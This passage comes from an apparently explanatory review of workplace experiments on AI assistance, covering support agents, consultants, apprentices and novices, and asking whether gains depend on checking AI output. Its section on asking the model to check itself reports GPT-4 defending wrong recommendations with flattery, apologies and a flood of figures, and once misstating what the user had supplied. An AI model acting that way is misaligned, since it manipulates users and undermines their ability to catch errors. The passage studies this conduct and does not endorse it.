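Support work at Alibaba is faster and more standardised than technical support. About three-quarters of the chats concern refunds. A chat lasts just under eight minutes, and agents usually have two or three open at once. The assistant, built on the company's Qwen language models, diagnoses the customer's problem and proposes a solution. For example, it might identify a question about a delayed exchange and propose speeding it up. The agent can send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

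Many agents made little use of it. On an average day, an agent with access used a suggestion in 29% of chats, and 18% of agents never used one. The effect of having the assistant is therefore smaller than the effect of using it. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, from an average of 3.46. It also raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by about 23 percentage points. If access affected ratings only through use, the effect of use is

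0.042 ÷ 0.228 ≈ 0.184

This is the estimated change in rating if an agent went from using the assistant in no chats to using it in every chat. It applies to agents who used the assistant because they had access, and it assumes that seeing a suggestion without sending it has no effect. Ni and colleagues found no clear change in results among agents who had access but never used the assistant, which supports that assumption.

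| | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | No effect | No effect |

The assistant made service faster and customers slightly happier, but it didn't solve more of their problems. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, whether or not the agent had AI. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change the company rules that determine what an agent can offer.

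They also divided the agents into fifths by average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The last three columns of this table show the effects of access.

| Agents by earlier rating | Average rating with access, before and during trial | Rating | Length of chat | Repeat contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 | −5.7% | No clear effect |
| Second fifth | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
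| Middle fifth | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 | −2.3% | No clear effect |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 → 3.67 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Top fifth | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 | No clear effect | +0.9 points |

Every group of agents identified problems faster. But among the top fifth of agents, the share of raters who gave one or two stars rose by 7 percentage points, and more customers came back with the same problem. These agents still got better ratings than the weakest agents, but by a much smaller margin than before.

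### Why the best agents got worse

Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to disrupted workflow. They suggest that top agents who used the assistant became more likely to turn to another open chat, leaving the first customer waiting. If top agents used the assistant in every chat, they would spend an estimated 27% more time away from each chat, though this figure is imprecise, and take 9% longer to reply. Replies slowed in the later stages, after the assistant had made its suggestions. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the chat, which suggests that customers felt it had ended too soon.

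The study found little sign that the problem was failed checking. Top agents used suggestions in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the weakest agents. The suggestions seem to have been equally good for both groups, because they matched the problem type that agents recorded at the end of each chat about as often for top agents as for weak ones. Top agents also didn't spend longer deciding whether to use a suggestion.

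Comparing the suggestion's problem type with the recorded one is the closest either study comes to measuring the ability to check AI output. The weakest agents used the suggestion in 40.4% of chats when the types matched and 37.0% when they didn't, compared with 19.7% and 15.5% for top agents. The weakest agents were barely selective, yet their ratings rose most. However, the measure is crude because it relies on keywords and often counts a harmless line such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch. It also doesn't assess whether the proposed solution was right. In a survey five months later, about half of the 35 top-ranked agents who left comments raised concerns about accuracy, so some may have noticed errors that the keywords missed.

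The evidence for disrupted workflow is weaker than the evidence against over-reliance, which is reasonable. Half of the top agents' switches took them to the opening stage of another chat, where the assistant is used, but so did 60% of the weakest agents' switches. In chats before the trial, customers gave lower ratings when the agent spent longer elsewhere, but that relationship implies that 27% more time away would lower a rating by only about 0.05 points. The estimated fall for a top agent who used the assistant in every chat is 1.5 points, so time away explains only a small part of it.

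Some of the decline may have nothing to do with AI. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, or roughly 37 per agent in the four weeks before the trial. Individual ratings vary so much that luck alone could move an agent's average by about 0.3 points in either direction. Many agents probably reached the top fifth through luck, and their ratings would have fallen the next month anyway. Bad luck would likewise have put some agents in the bottom fifth, and their ratings would have recovered.

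Comparing top agents who had the assistant with top agents who didn't would rule this out. Ni and colleagues describe their estimates as making this comparison, but the equation they list allows for differences between agents and between days, not for each fifth of agents following its own path over time. It therefore seems to compare top agents who had the assistant with agents of every level who didn't. The estimated effects are also close to the raw changes in the ratings of agents with access, as expected if the equation did not remove the effect of luck. The evidence on workflow could have the same flaw, because agents probably also replied unusually promptly in months when their ratings were unusually high.

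This doesn't affect the average results, because the lottery spread lucky and unlucky agents evenly between the two groups. But it means the weakest agents' gains are probably overstated, and the best agents' losses may be partly or even entirely an artefact. At the software firm, the weakest agents gained most and the check for luck was reassuring, which makes some levelling at Alibaba more believable. The firm's results give less support to the decline among Alibaba's best agents, because the decline at the firm was small.

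### Why poor checkers could gain

Checking took these agents little time, so C was small in the formula for net gain, T − C − p(1 − d)L. At Alibaba they took about six to eight seconds to decide on a suggestion. The loss from an error, L, was usually small too, because company rules limited what an agent could offer, and a customer who wanted an exchange could correct an agent who had started on a refund. Customers also raised d, the chance that somebody caught an error, however well the agent checked.

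Under these conditions, differences in checking ability matter little, and who gains depends mainly on T, the value of the time saved. The weaker agents had the advantage here because they had more to learn from the assistant and, at the software firm, were slower to begin with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI similarly narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger management consultants on tasks within its abilities.

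The support agents' results are compatible with the verification claim but aren't strong evidence for it, because room to improve, borrowed expertise and a task that suits AI could have produced the same pattern. Neither study planted errors in the suggestions or compared problems the customer can test at once, such as a failed login, with ones the customer can't, such as a tax question. Both studies do show that people can gain from AI output without being good at judging it, provided the output is mostly reliable, bad suggestions do limited damage, and a customer can quickly tell them when a suggestion is wrong.

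## Management consultants on tasks AI could and could not do

Customers quickly caught many of the support agents' mistakes, but management consultants mostly have to catch the AI's mistakes themselves. In a 2023 experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) studied how consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with GPT-4, then the strongest AI model available. Consultants with GPT-4 did better work on product development than those without it, but more of them got a business case wrong.

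The 758 participants were early in their careers at BCG, a firm that admits about 1% of applicants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 385 of them the product tasks and the other 373 the business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which measured their baseline performance. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. Participants had a reason to do well, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus unless they finished in the bottom 5%, and BCG told supervisors who had finished in the top 20%.

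### Inventing a shoe

In the product tasks, consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into groups of customers and drafting a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on these tasks, which put the tasks inside its capability frontier. Business school students scored each answer from 1 to 10 on creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, without knowing who had used AI.

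| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

People with experience in footwear design scored the same work and found slightly larger gains, so fluent prose doesn't seem to have inflated the original scores. The gains shrank to between 12% and 14% when design graders judged each shoe idea separately and only on its creativity.

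Consultants in the bottom half by baseline performance improved more than those in the top half, though both halves improved a lot. The evidence that AI narrowed the gap is weaker than the evidence that it raised scores on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each half's scores on the baseline task with its scores on the shoe tasks, among consultants who had AI. As at Alibaba, some people probably landed in the bottom half through bad luck and would have scored higher the next time even without AI. Baseline scores were also a poor guide to later ones, since across the three groups a consultant who scored one point higher on the baseline task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks.

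The quality of the consultants' work varied more with AI than without it. The standard deviation of quality scores, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4, and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. Weaker consultants may still have gained more on average, but new differences in quality appeared, perhaps because some people used the tool better than others.

People who were bad at checking AI output could do little damage on these tasks. A list of shoe ideas has no single right answer, and a weak idea does no harm if the list also contains a good one. The graders also didn't score accuracy, so if GPT-4 had invented a figure about the market for hiking boots, the answer could still have earned a high mark for analysis or persuasiveness. The chance of a serious error in the formula for net gain was therefore low, partly because of the tasks and partly because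 of the grading.

### The brand case

In the business case, participants had to tell the chief executive of a fictitious company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, and how to improve that brand. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. In an invented example, the figures show one brand growing fastest, but a manager mentions in passing that most of its sales last year came from a single order that won't be repeated.

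Dell'Acqua and colleagues wanted a case that consultants would do well on but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews. They started with the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews and adjusted it over several rounds of testing.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
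| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the answer (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The share of correct answers in the two AI groups combined was 19 percentage points lower than in the group without AI. Because people were assigned to groups at random, about 84% of those with AI could presumably have solved the case without it. So at least 14 in every 100 people given only GPT-4, and 24 in every 100 given the overview as well, got the case wrong when they would otherwise have got it right. The true numbers are higher if GPT-4 also helped some people who would have failed alone.

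This counts against any version of the verification claim that treats expertise as enough. To find GPT-4's error, a consultant had to read the interviews closely and connect them to the spreadsheet, which is also how people solved the case without AI. Most of these consultants could do that, but some of those with AI evidently didn't. They knew enough to find and fix the error, but probably didn't realise they needed to check.

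Most consultants who used AI still chose the right brand. Some must have overruled GPT-4, ignored it or steered it to the right answer, unless it sometimes reached that answer without help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured the consultants' final recommendations, not how often GPT-4's own answer was wrong, so their results don't show what share of its errors the consultants caught.

Consultants with AI finished about nine minutes sooner on average than those without it, instead of spending that time checking. If a consultant's time is worth $120 an hour, they saved $18. But they were 19 percentage points more likely to make a wrong recommendation. Leaving aside the better writing, AI was worth using on this case only if a wrong recommendation cost less than $18 ÷ 0.19, or about $95. Investing in the wrong brand would cost a real company far more than that.

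The consultants may have been making the same trade-off as Amir in the worker model. They could move on as soon as they finished the case, so the time they saved was their own. Or they may have thought GPT-4 was better at the case than it was. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. An employer might solve the first problem with better incentives, but they would do less about the second.

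The overview seems to have lowered accuracy further. People who received it spent less time on the case and got it right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect. But there is no sign that the overview helped people notice when GPT-4 was wrong. It may have made them more confident in the tool, although the experiment didn't test this.

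### Which consultants did AI harm?

If the verification claim is right, AI should have done the most harm to the consultants who were worst at checking its output. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand, after controlling for their group and their performance on the baseline task, which might seem to confirm the claim.

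That figure is a main effect, the average difference between newer and longer-serving consultants across all three groups, including the one without AI. It doesn't show that AI harmed new consultants more, because they may have been worse at the case anyway. To find out whether AI widened the gap, Dell'Acqua and colleagues would have needed a term like β₃ in the equation for heterogeneous effects, but their equation for the brand case doesn't include one.

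People who got the first, baseline case right were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the brand case right, but this too is an average over people with and without AI. The experiment therefore shows that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants on tasks where checking hardly mattered, but not who lost most from using it on the brand case, where checking did matter. Because a weak consultant at BCG would be a strong one at most firms, even a clear answer would cover only a narrow range of ability.

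### Wrong answers that read well

AI made the consultants' recommendations read better, whether or not they were right. Other BCG consultants and business school students scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherent reasoning, without knowing which brand was correct. GPT-4 raised these scores by about one point on the ten-point scale, and by about one and a half points for consultants who had also received the overview.

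The gain was at least as large among people who chose the wrong brand. Without AI, wrong answers scored 5.3 on average and right ones 6.0. Adding the estimated effect of AI brings the average for wrong answers to about 7, so a wrong answer written with AI probably read better than a right answer written without it. The estimate is rough, because only about 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand, and they may have differed from the people who chose it with AI.

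Even before AI, polished writing was only a weak sign that work was correct, but managers often relied on it when reviewing a junior colleague's work, skimming the clear parts and reading closely where the argument was muddled. AI can make a mistaken argument read clearly. To find the error, the manager then has to go back to the interviews, which takes much longer than reading the recommendation. One person's unchecked AI use can therefore mean that everyone who handles the work afterwards has to spend more time checking it.

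The graders weren't trying to find errors, so their scores don't show how many a careful reviewer would miss. But consulting firms' own publications give some reason for concern. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) reports that an investigation found a KPMG paper was full of AI fabrications. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) describes a similar accusation about a paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. A fictitious citation is much easier to catch than the error in the brand case, because anyone can look up the reference. So if the accusations are right, it is more likely that nobody checked the references than that the firms lacked the expertise to catch the errors.

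The coherence scores also make the contrast between the two sets of tasks less clear. The graders judged the shoe tasks on qualities such as creativity and persuasiveness, but the brand case had a right answer. If Dell'Acqua and colleagues had judged the brand case only on how well the recommendations read, AI would have looked like a success there too. Some of the shoe work may also have contained errors that the grading couldn't reveal. The brand case included work on both sides of the capability frontier, since GPT-4 was good at writing up a recommendation but bad at choosing which brand to recommend.

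### Asking the model to check itself

Some consultants doubted GPT-4's answer and tried to check it by questioning GPT-4. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied these conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), a working paper that shares several authors with the main experiment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies to 72 consultants working on the brand case, using records that contained 4,339 prompts.

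Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, the same number that had AI for the brand case. The 72 were probably the ones in that group who tried to validate an answer. The prompts probably came from all 244, because 72 people would each have had to send about 60 prompts in roughly half an hour.

When the consultants checked facts, pointed out flaws and pushed back, GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation, more intensely the harder they pressed, according to Keith Ferrazzi's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. Its first replies added statistics and analysis to support the same conclusion. If the consultant kept pressing, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent, but the recommendation didn't change. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility,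 to logic and to its rapport with the user. One reply apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data.

Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". It could defeat a check because a consultant who asks about one doubtful figure gets back a page of new ones, each of which also needs checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output*, which summarises the research, warns that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement. In the formula, asking for reassurance can raise the checking cost without making the user more likely to find the error.

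The conversations may not support everything the name suggests. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, so a longer justification is to be expected. A defence of a right answer could also look much the same as a defence of a wrong one. The records show what GPT-4 wrote when consultants challenged it, but not what those consultants would have recommended if it had not defended its answer. To measure that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a model that defends its answers or one that doesn't.

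Downes (2026) objects that the research used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4's arguments would have supported a reasonable opinion. The main experiment gives some reason to reject the second objection, because 84% of the consultants without AI independently chose the brand that the designers considered correct. That doesn't prove they were right, but people with the same evidence would probably not agree so often if the choice were a matter of taste.

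The age of the model is a better objection, because other models have shown a different weakness. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how readily language models change their answers when a user disagrees. Casual, confident disagreement was the most persuasive but among the least effective at improving accuracy. Disagreement backed by full reasoning improved accuracy more. The models were also more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones, so pushing back can still help.

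A user still can't learn much from whether a model keeps its answer when challenged. GPT-4 defended a wrong recommendation, and other models sometimes dropped correct ones because a user sounded confident. Pushing back works better for users who can explain what is wrong with the answer, and they already have most of the knowledge needed to check it. In the brand case, the reliable check was to go back to the interviews. Walsh likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat, as well as having separate AI systems critique the output and training staff to recognise persuasive tactics.

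### What newer models change

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task outside the frontier, and they designed it so that a particular model would fail. The fall of 19 percentage points therefore shows that AI can make skilled people worse at work they know well, but not how often this happens. The setting also encouraged people to use AI, and nearly everyone who had it did. Consultants who were free to choose might not have used it on a case like this, or might have relied on it just as much.

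Models have improved a great deal since 2023. The best current ones are good at connecting a spreadsheet to a few pages of interviews, and they would very probably choose the right brand. If they did, the habits that hurt the consultants in 2023 would do no harm on this case, and someone who pasted in the files and accepted the answer would finish sooner and be right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

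But users of a stronger model don't automatically know where the frontier has moved. People learn what a tool can do mostly by using it, and each new model makes some of that experience out of date. A consultant who learned in 2023 to distrust GPT-4 on interview notes might now waste time checking a newer model's work that is nearly always right, while trusting it on some harder task that it gets wrong. Rare errors are also difficult to stay alert for, because someone using a model that is right 99 times out of 100 gets little practice at noticing mistakes.

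Some failures may also have little to do with how capable the model is. A better model could find the decisive facts in the brand case because they were in the files, but in real consulting work such facts may not be in any file. Suppose a client's founder has said over lunch that one brand is not for sale, regardless of the financial case for selling. A model that sees only the documents could reason correctly from them and still recommend selling that brand. The consultant who was at the lunch would catch the mistake, but a reviewer who wasn't there could find nothing wrong with the recommendation.

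The BCG consultants were working in their own field, where most of them could have solved the case without AI. People who use AI for work they were never trained to do, as other BCG consultants did in a later data science trial, can't do the job themselves if the AI fails.

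## Workers attempting tasks outside their training

People who attempt work they never trained for tend to know less about what a good result looks like. If people gain from AI only as far as they can judge its output, these users should gain little. Researchers have tested this with consultants writing code, software developers writing marketing articles, apprentices doing engineers' work, and adults with little higher education diagnosing a business problem. Most of them did much better with AI, although better-trained people still outperformed them on some tasks.

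### Code from people who had never coded

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* describes a spring 2024 experiment in which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants tasks that the firm would normally assign to a data scientist. Of the 573 who started, 487 submitted work for both of their 90-minute tasks. Roughly half had GPT-4 and a short training session on using it. The others had similar training in using Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the same kinds of tasks without AI.

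In the coding task, consultants had to write a Python program that cleaned and combined two files of sales data, then picked out the top five customers. GPT-4 got this wrong when it was simply given the question. The researchers divided the task into ten steps and gave credit for each, according to *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper. Consultants without AI scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and those with AI scored 14 points below. Even consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score with AI, compared with 29% without it, according to BCG's own report on the trial, *GenAI Doesn’t Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024).

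According to the earlier version, consultants with AI did as well as the data scientists on this task. The current version rejects that claim. The 14-point shortfall is a rough estimate, compatible with anything from no gap to one of about 30 points, so it was never good evidence that the groups performed equally.

Partial credit also obscures how few consultants completed the task. Only five of the 167 who submitted code with AI named the five correct customers, and nobody without AI did. Many probably ran out of time, but a client who needed those names would have received a wrong or incomplete list from almost every consultant.

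The consultants had some ability to check their results. Sack and colleagues point out that most of them clean data at work with tools that need no code, so they knew roughly what a correct result should look like. Someone who can't write Python can still see that a column of dates contains invalid entries. The researchers also gave them written guidance on how to clean the data. Checking this task took less expertise than doing it, so the consultants' large gains are easier to reconcile with the claim that the ability to check AI output decides who benefits than they first appear.

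*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, found similarly large gains in a trial with 673 final-year German IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools. After a first task without AI, each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two deliberately beyond it. The advanced work included developing algorithms to forecast purchases and planning a company's move to cloud computing, according to *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte*, a press release from BIBB, the German vocational training institute that took part. One group had ChatGPT Pro and the other had no internet access. The trial's advance plan, *New Technologies and Productivity* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), allowed 20 minutes for each of these tasks and listed GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the available models.

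AI roughly doubled the apprentices' scores overall. It raised them by 26 to 31 percentage points of the maximum mark on the advanced tasks, and by more, up to 44 points, on the task from the curriculum. A search engine, which the comparison group lacked, would probably have produced some of these gains.

Some of the gain also came from apprentices who would otherwise have left the answer blank. With AI, the share who submitted something rose most on the tasks that apprentices without it found hardest. Submitting something earns marks in an exam, but an employer might prefer no plan for the company's servers to a plausible but wrong one. Among apprentices who submitted something, though, those with AI scored higher, whereas in the film-detail experiments the answers got worse.

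### A business problem and two levels of schooling

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Of these, 520 had finished high school but had completed less than half of any later course, and 654 had gone further. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a café. They had to study a short report containing text, a table and a figure, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that already had access to the report. The others were supposed to work alone, but the researchers estimate that 13% of them secretly used AI.

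The scores in this table are in standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI.

| | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the reply | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Found the root cause | 50% | 84% | 65% | 88% |
| Score on later questions, AI removed | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

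AI cut the performance gap between more and less educated people by about three-quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations. The remaining gap could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

They didn't need to work hard on the AI's answer to get these scores. People who used the assistant pasted in its full text in 64% of their replies. Among people who asked for help with most parts of the task, Cruces and colleagues found that those who spent a long time on it scored 1.88 and those who spent less time scored 1.97, a difference that could easily be chance. People chose their own pace, so the quick ones may have been more able. Still, if people had needed to check the assistant's work carefully to benefit from it, those who took their time should have scored higher.

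The task suited the AI, which had all the information it needed and usually found the root cause when asked. The task was also manageable for most participants. The researchers had piloted it to make sure that less educated people could complete it alone, and half of those without AI found the root cause. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people doing difficult work than about people doing work they couldn't have done at all.

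### Where AI did not make up for missing knowledge

GPT-4 helped least on BCG's third task, which followed coding and a statistics exercise. Consultants had to use records of international football matches to model how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy. GPT-4 was likely to misinterpret the goal if someone pasted in the whole task. Consultants using GPT-4 scored 26 points below the data scientists, and those without it scored 43 points below.

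Wiles and colleagues also compared consultants by how much coding experience they reported. The figures below show how many percentage points each group fell short of the data scientists' average.

| Task | Never coded, no AI | Never coded, with AI | Competent coders, no AI | Competent coders, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 71 | 16 | 56 | 5 |
| Statistics | 45 | 14 | 21 | 5 |
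| Prediction | 43 | 34 | 47 | 20 |

On the statistics task, the coders' lead over people who had never coded fell from 24 points without AI to 9 with it. On the prediction task, the two groups did about equally badly without AI, but the coders were 14 points ahead with it. This matches the testable version of the verification claim, which predicts that where the AI often goes wrong, people better placed to notice gain more from it.

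The evidence is thin, though. Chance alone would produce a difference in gains as large as the one on the prediction task about 12% of the time. The task also had no single right answer, so the researchers scored consultants by how close their figures came to the data scientists' figures, which is an imperfect measure. Coders may have asked better questions rather than checked the answers better. Sack and colleagues credit an "engineering mindset", the habit of breaking a problem into parts that a person can check and correct, which would help with both asking and checking.

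*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading firm, that compared employees whose usual work was more or less similar to a specialist's. The researchers asked them to plan and then write an article of the kind the firm publishes on its website. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who wrote such articles regularly, 26 marketing specialists who didn't, and 40 developers, data scientists and other technology specialists. The researchers chose at random who could use the firm's own AI tools. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5.

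| Average rating | Web analysts | Marketing specialists | Technology specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline, no AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.42 |

AI closed the gap with the analysts on outlines. On the articles themselves, marketing specialists using AI matched the analysts, but technology specialists averaged about 3.4 with or without it. The researchers call this limit the "GenAI wall".

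Their interviews suggest that checking is part of the explanation. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports that many technology specialists copied the AI's text because they couldn't tell what to keep and what to change. Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI at IG, told the magazine that the marketing specialists "knew what good content looked like". If the technology specialists mostly submitted the AI's draft unchanged, the draft alone would have scored about 3.4, and the marketing specialists' edits added half a point.

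But the marketing specialists may also have started with better drafts. Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, says they were better at finding the information they needed (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). He also suggests that outlines follow a structure that suits technical people, while writing is less structured. The experiment didn't test whether the technology specialists could tell a good draft from a poor one. It was also small. Twelve analysts were split between working with and without AI, so each of their averages is based on only a handful of people.

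The wall concerns quality, but the technology specialists may well have saved time. Across all participants, writing an article took 22 minutes with AI and 87 minutes without it. If the technology specialists had a similar saving, they produced an article of the same standard much faster. That would benefit people who can't judge the output when their firm needs only a passable article, but it would be less useful when the firm needs a good one.

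### Finding errors on request

Of the tasks in these trials, BCG's statistics task came closest to measuring how well people detect errors. Wiles and colleagues asked consultants to find what was wrong with an analysis, of the kind ChatGPT might produce, for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage. Consultants without AI scored 42 points below the data scientists on this part, while those with AI scored about 3 points below. AI raised scores by 19 points on questions about interpreting graphs and by 7 points on probability questions.

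AI can therefore supply some of the expertise needed to check AI work. The researchers had told participants not to paste the questions into ChatGPT, so the consultants had to explain the problem to it themselves, and most still got useful help. But they knew they were looking for errors. In the brand case, consultants had no such warning, and those who questioned GPT-4 were asking it about its own answer. The statistics result shows that people can use AI to find mistakes when told to look for them. It doesn't show whether they would know that a check is needed, which is the first part of verification capacity.

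Using AI seems to have made consultants worse at judging what it could do. After the tasks, everyone estimated the chance that GPT-4 could answer each of seven questions. Consultants who had spent the afternoon using it, mostly with success, were more confident than the others. The difference averaged about 7 percentage points for four questions that GPT-4 almost always got wrong and about 3 points for three that it usually got right. One of the four was about the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. That is very different from data science, and the consultants may have judged GPT-4 better on the kind of work they had just done.

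Before the experiment, some consultants were better than others at guessing what GPT-4 could do. On the prediction task, the better guessers gained 32 points from AI, compared with 13 for the rest. Gains did not clearly differ on coding and statistics, where GPT-4 was more helpful. This fits the idea that knowing what AI can do matters most when it is unreliable. However, most of the difference in gains on the prediction task is because the better guessers had done worse than the others without AI. With AI, they were only about 7 points ahead. The result is also barely statistically significant, and it was one of several such comparisons.

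Among the German apprentices, those whose self-rated AI skills were above the median generally gained more. The ratings covered skills such as writing useful prompts and recognising errors in AI answers. Brosch and colleagues traced the pattern to the questions about using AI well rather than those about understanding how it works. Earlier schooling made no consistent difference. These results suggest that the ability to check AI output may matter, but the ratings combine prompting with spotting errors, so we can't tell which helped. People who think they are good at catching mistakes may also be wrong about that.

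### What people could do without the AI

Workers who learn to code while using AI will be better able to check its later output, but producing good code with AI doesn't necessarily teach them to code. At the end of the BCG trial, consultants answered questions without AI on technical subjects such as filtering data in Python and handling missing values. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used GPT-4 did better. They compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

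AI should not be blamed for this, since consultants who had done the coding task knew no more about coding afterwards than those who had done something else. Ninety minutes was probably too short for anyone to learn much, and nobody had told them there would be a test.

AI users did better in the other trials, which asked people about the work they had just done. After each task, the German apprentices answered four questions about the material without help. Those who had used ChatGPT understood it at least as well as those who hadn't, and better on several tasks. In Argentina, participants had to tell an imaginary boss the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. They still scored 0.20 below more educated people who had used it. The gap without AI was 0.30, but the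 difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

Scores varied widely around these averages among the heaviest users of the Argentine assistant. Those who spent longer on the task scored 0.73 on the later questions, and those who hurried scored 0.07, although both groups had submitted equally good replies. Again, people chose their own pace, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. The hurried users' replies were good because the assistant was usually right, but someone who couldn't say what the problem was after sending a correct diagnosis would have had trouble noticing a wrong one.

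### Gains without expertise

These trials refute a strong form of the verification claim, that people benefit from AI only as far as they can judge its output. People who had never coded produced most of a working program. In Argentina, people who hurried through the task and pasted in the AI's answer did as well as anyone.

The formula for net gain, T − C − p(1 − d)L, accounts for this without assuming that novices are good checkers. The value of the AI's work, T, is very large for someone who couldn't have done the job otherwise. The loss from a missed error, L, was close to zero in the experiment because nobody acted on the answers, but it may be larger elsewhere. Suppose a café manager uses AI for a diagnosis that would have cost $400 from a consultant. If 16% of the diagnoses are wrong, as they were for less educated people with AI, and the manager never notices, using AI loses money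 once the average mistake costs more than $400 ÷ 0.16 = $2,500. Closing the wrong branch would cost far more than that, though a useless change to the menu might cost less.

The remaining gap to experts is harder to explain. The BCG comparison probably understates it, because the data scientists worked without AI and might have done better with it. The comparisons with IG's analysts and the more educated Argentines are fairer, because everyone had the same tools. In Argentina, the more educated gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were 10 percentage points less likely to paste in its text in full. Better instructions would improve the first draft. Those who reworked the text may have checked it, or may only have preferred their own wording. None of the trials separated skill at instructing the AI from skill at checking its output. Stronger models will shrink the part of the gap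 that comes from the AI's mistakes. GPT-4 failed the BCG tasks in 2024, but current models would very probably complete the coding task without help.

In every trial, someone other than the user decided whether the work was right. BCG's data scientists wrote the marking scheme, IG's executives rated the articles, and an AI model graded the Argentine replies, while two students marked a sample to confirm its scores. The researchers didn't test whether participants knew which of their own answers were wrong. An employer who hands such work to a novice usually has no marking scheme, so somebody qualified has to review the work. Sack and colleagues recommend regular reviews because "an overconfident generalist may not always know when to ask for support".

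That review offsets some of the time saved. Consultants with AI took about 70 minutes on the coding task, roughly 10% less than the data scientists, who therefore needed about 77. If a data scientist then takes 20 minutes to check and repair the consultant's code, the firm has used 90 minutes of staff time on a 77-minute job. The firm might still benefit, because it has freed almost an hour of the data scientist's time, which may be in shorter supply. If the review takes longer than 77 minutes, the data scientist should have done the job alone.

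## Small-business owners in Kenya following AI advice

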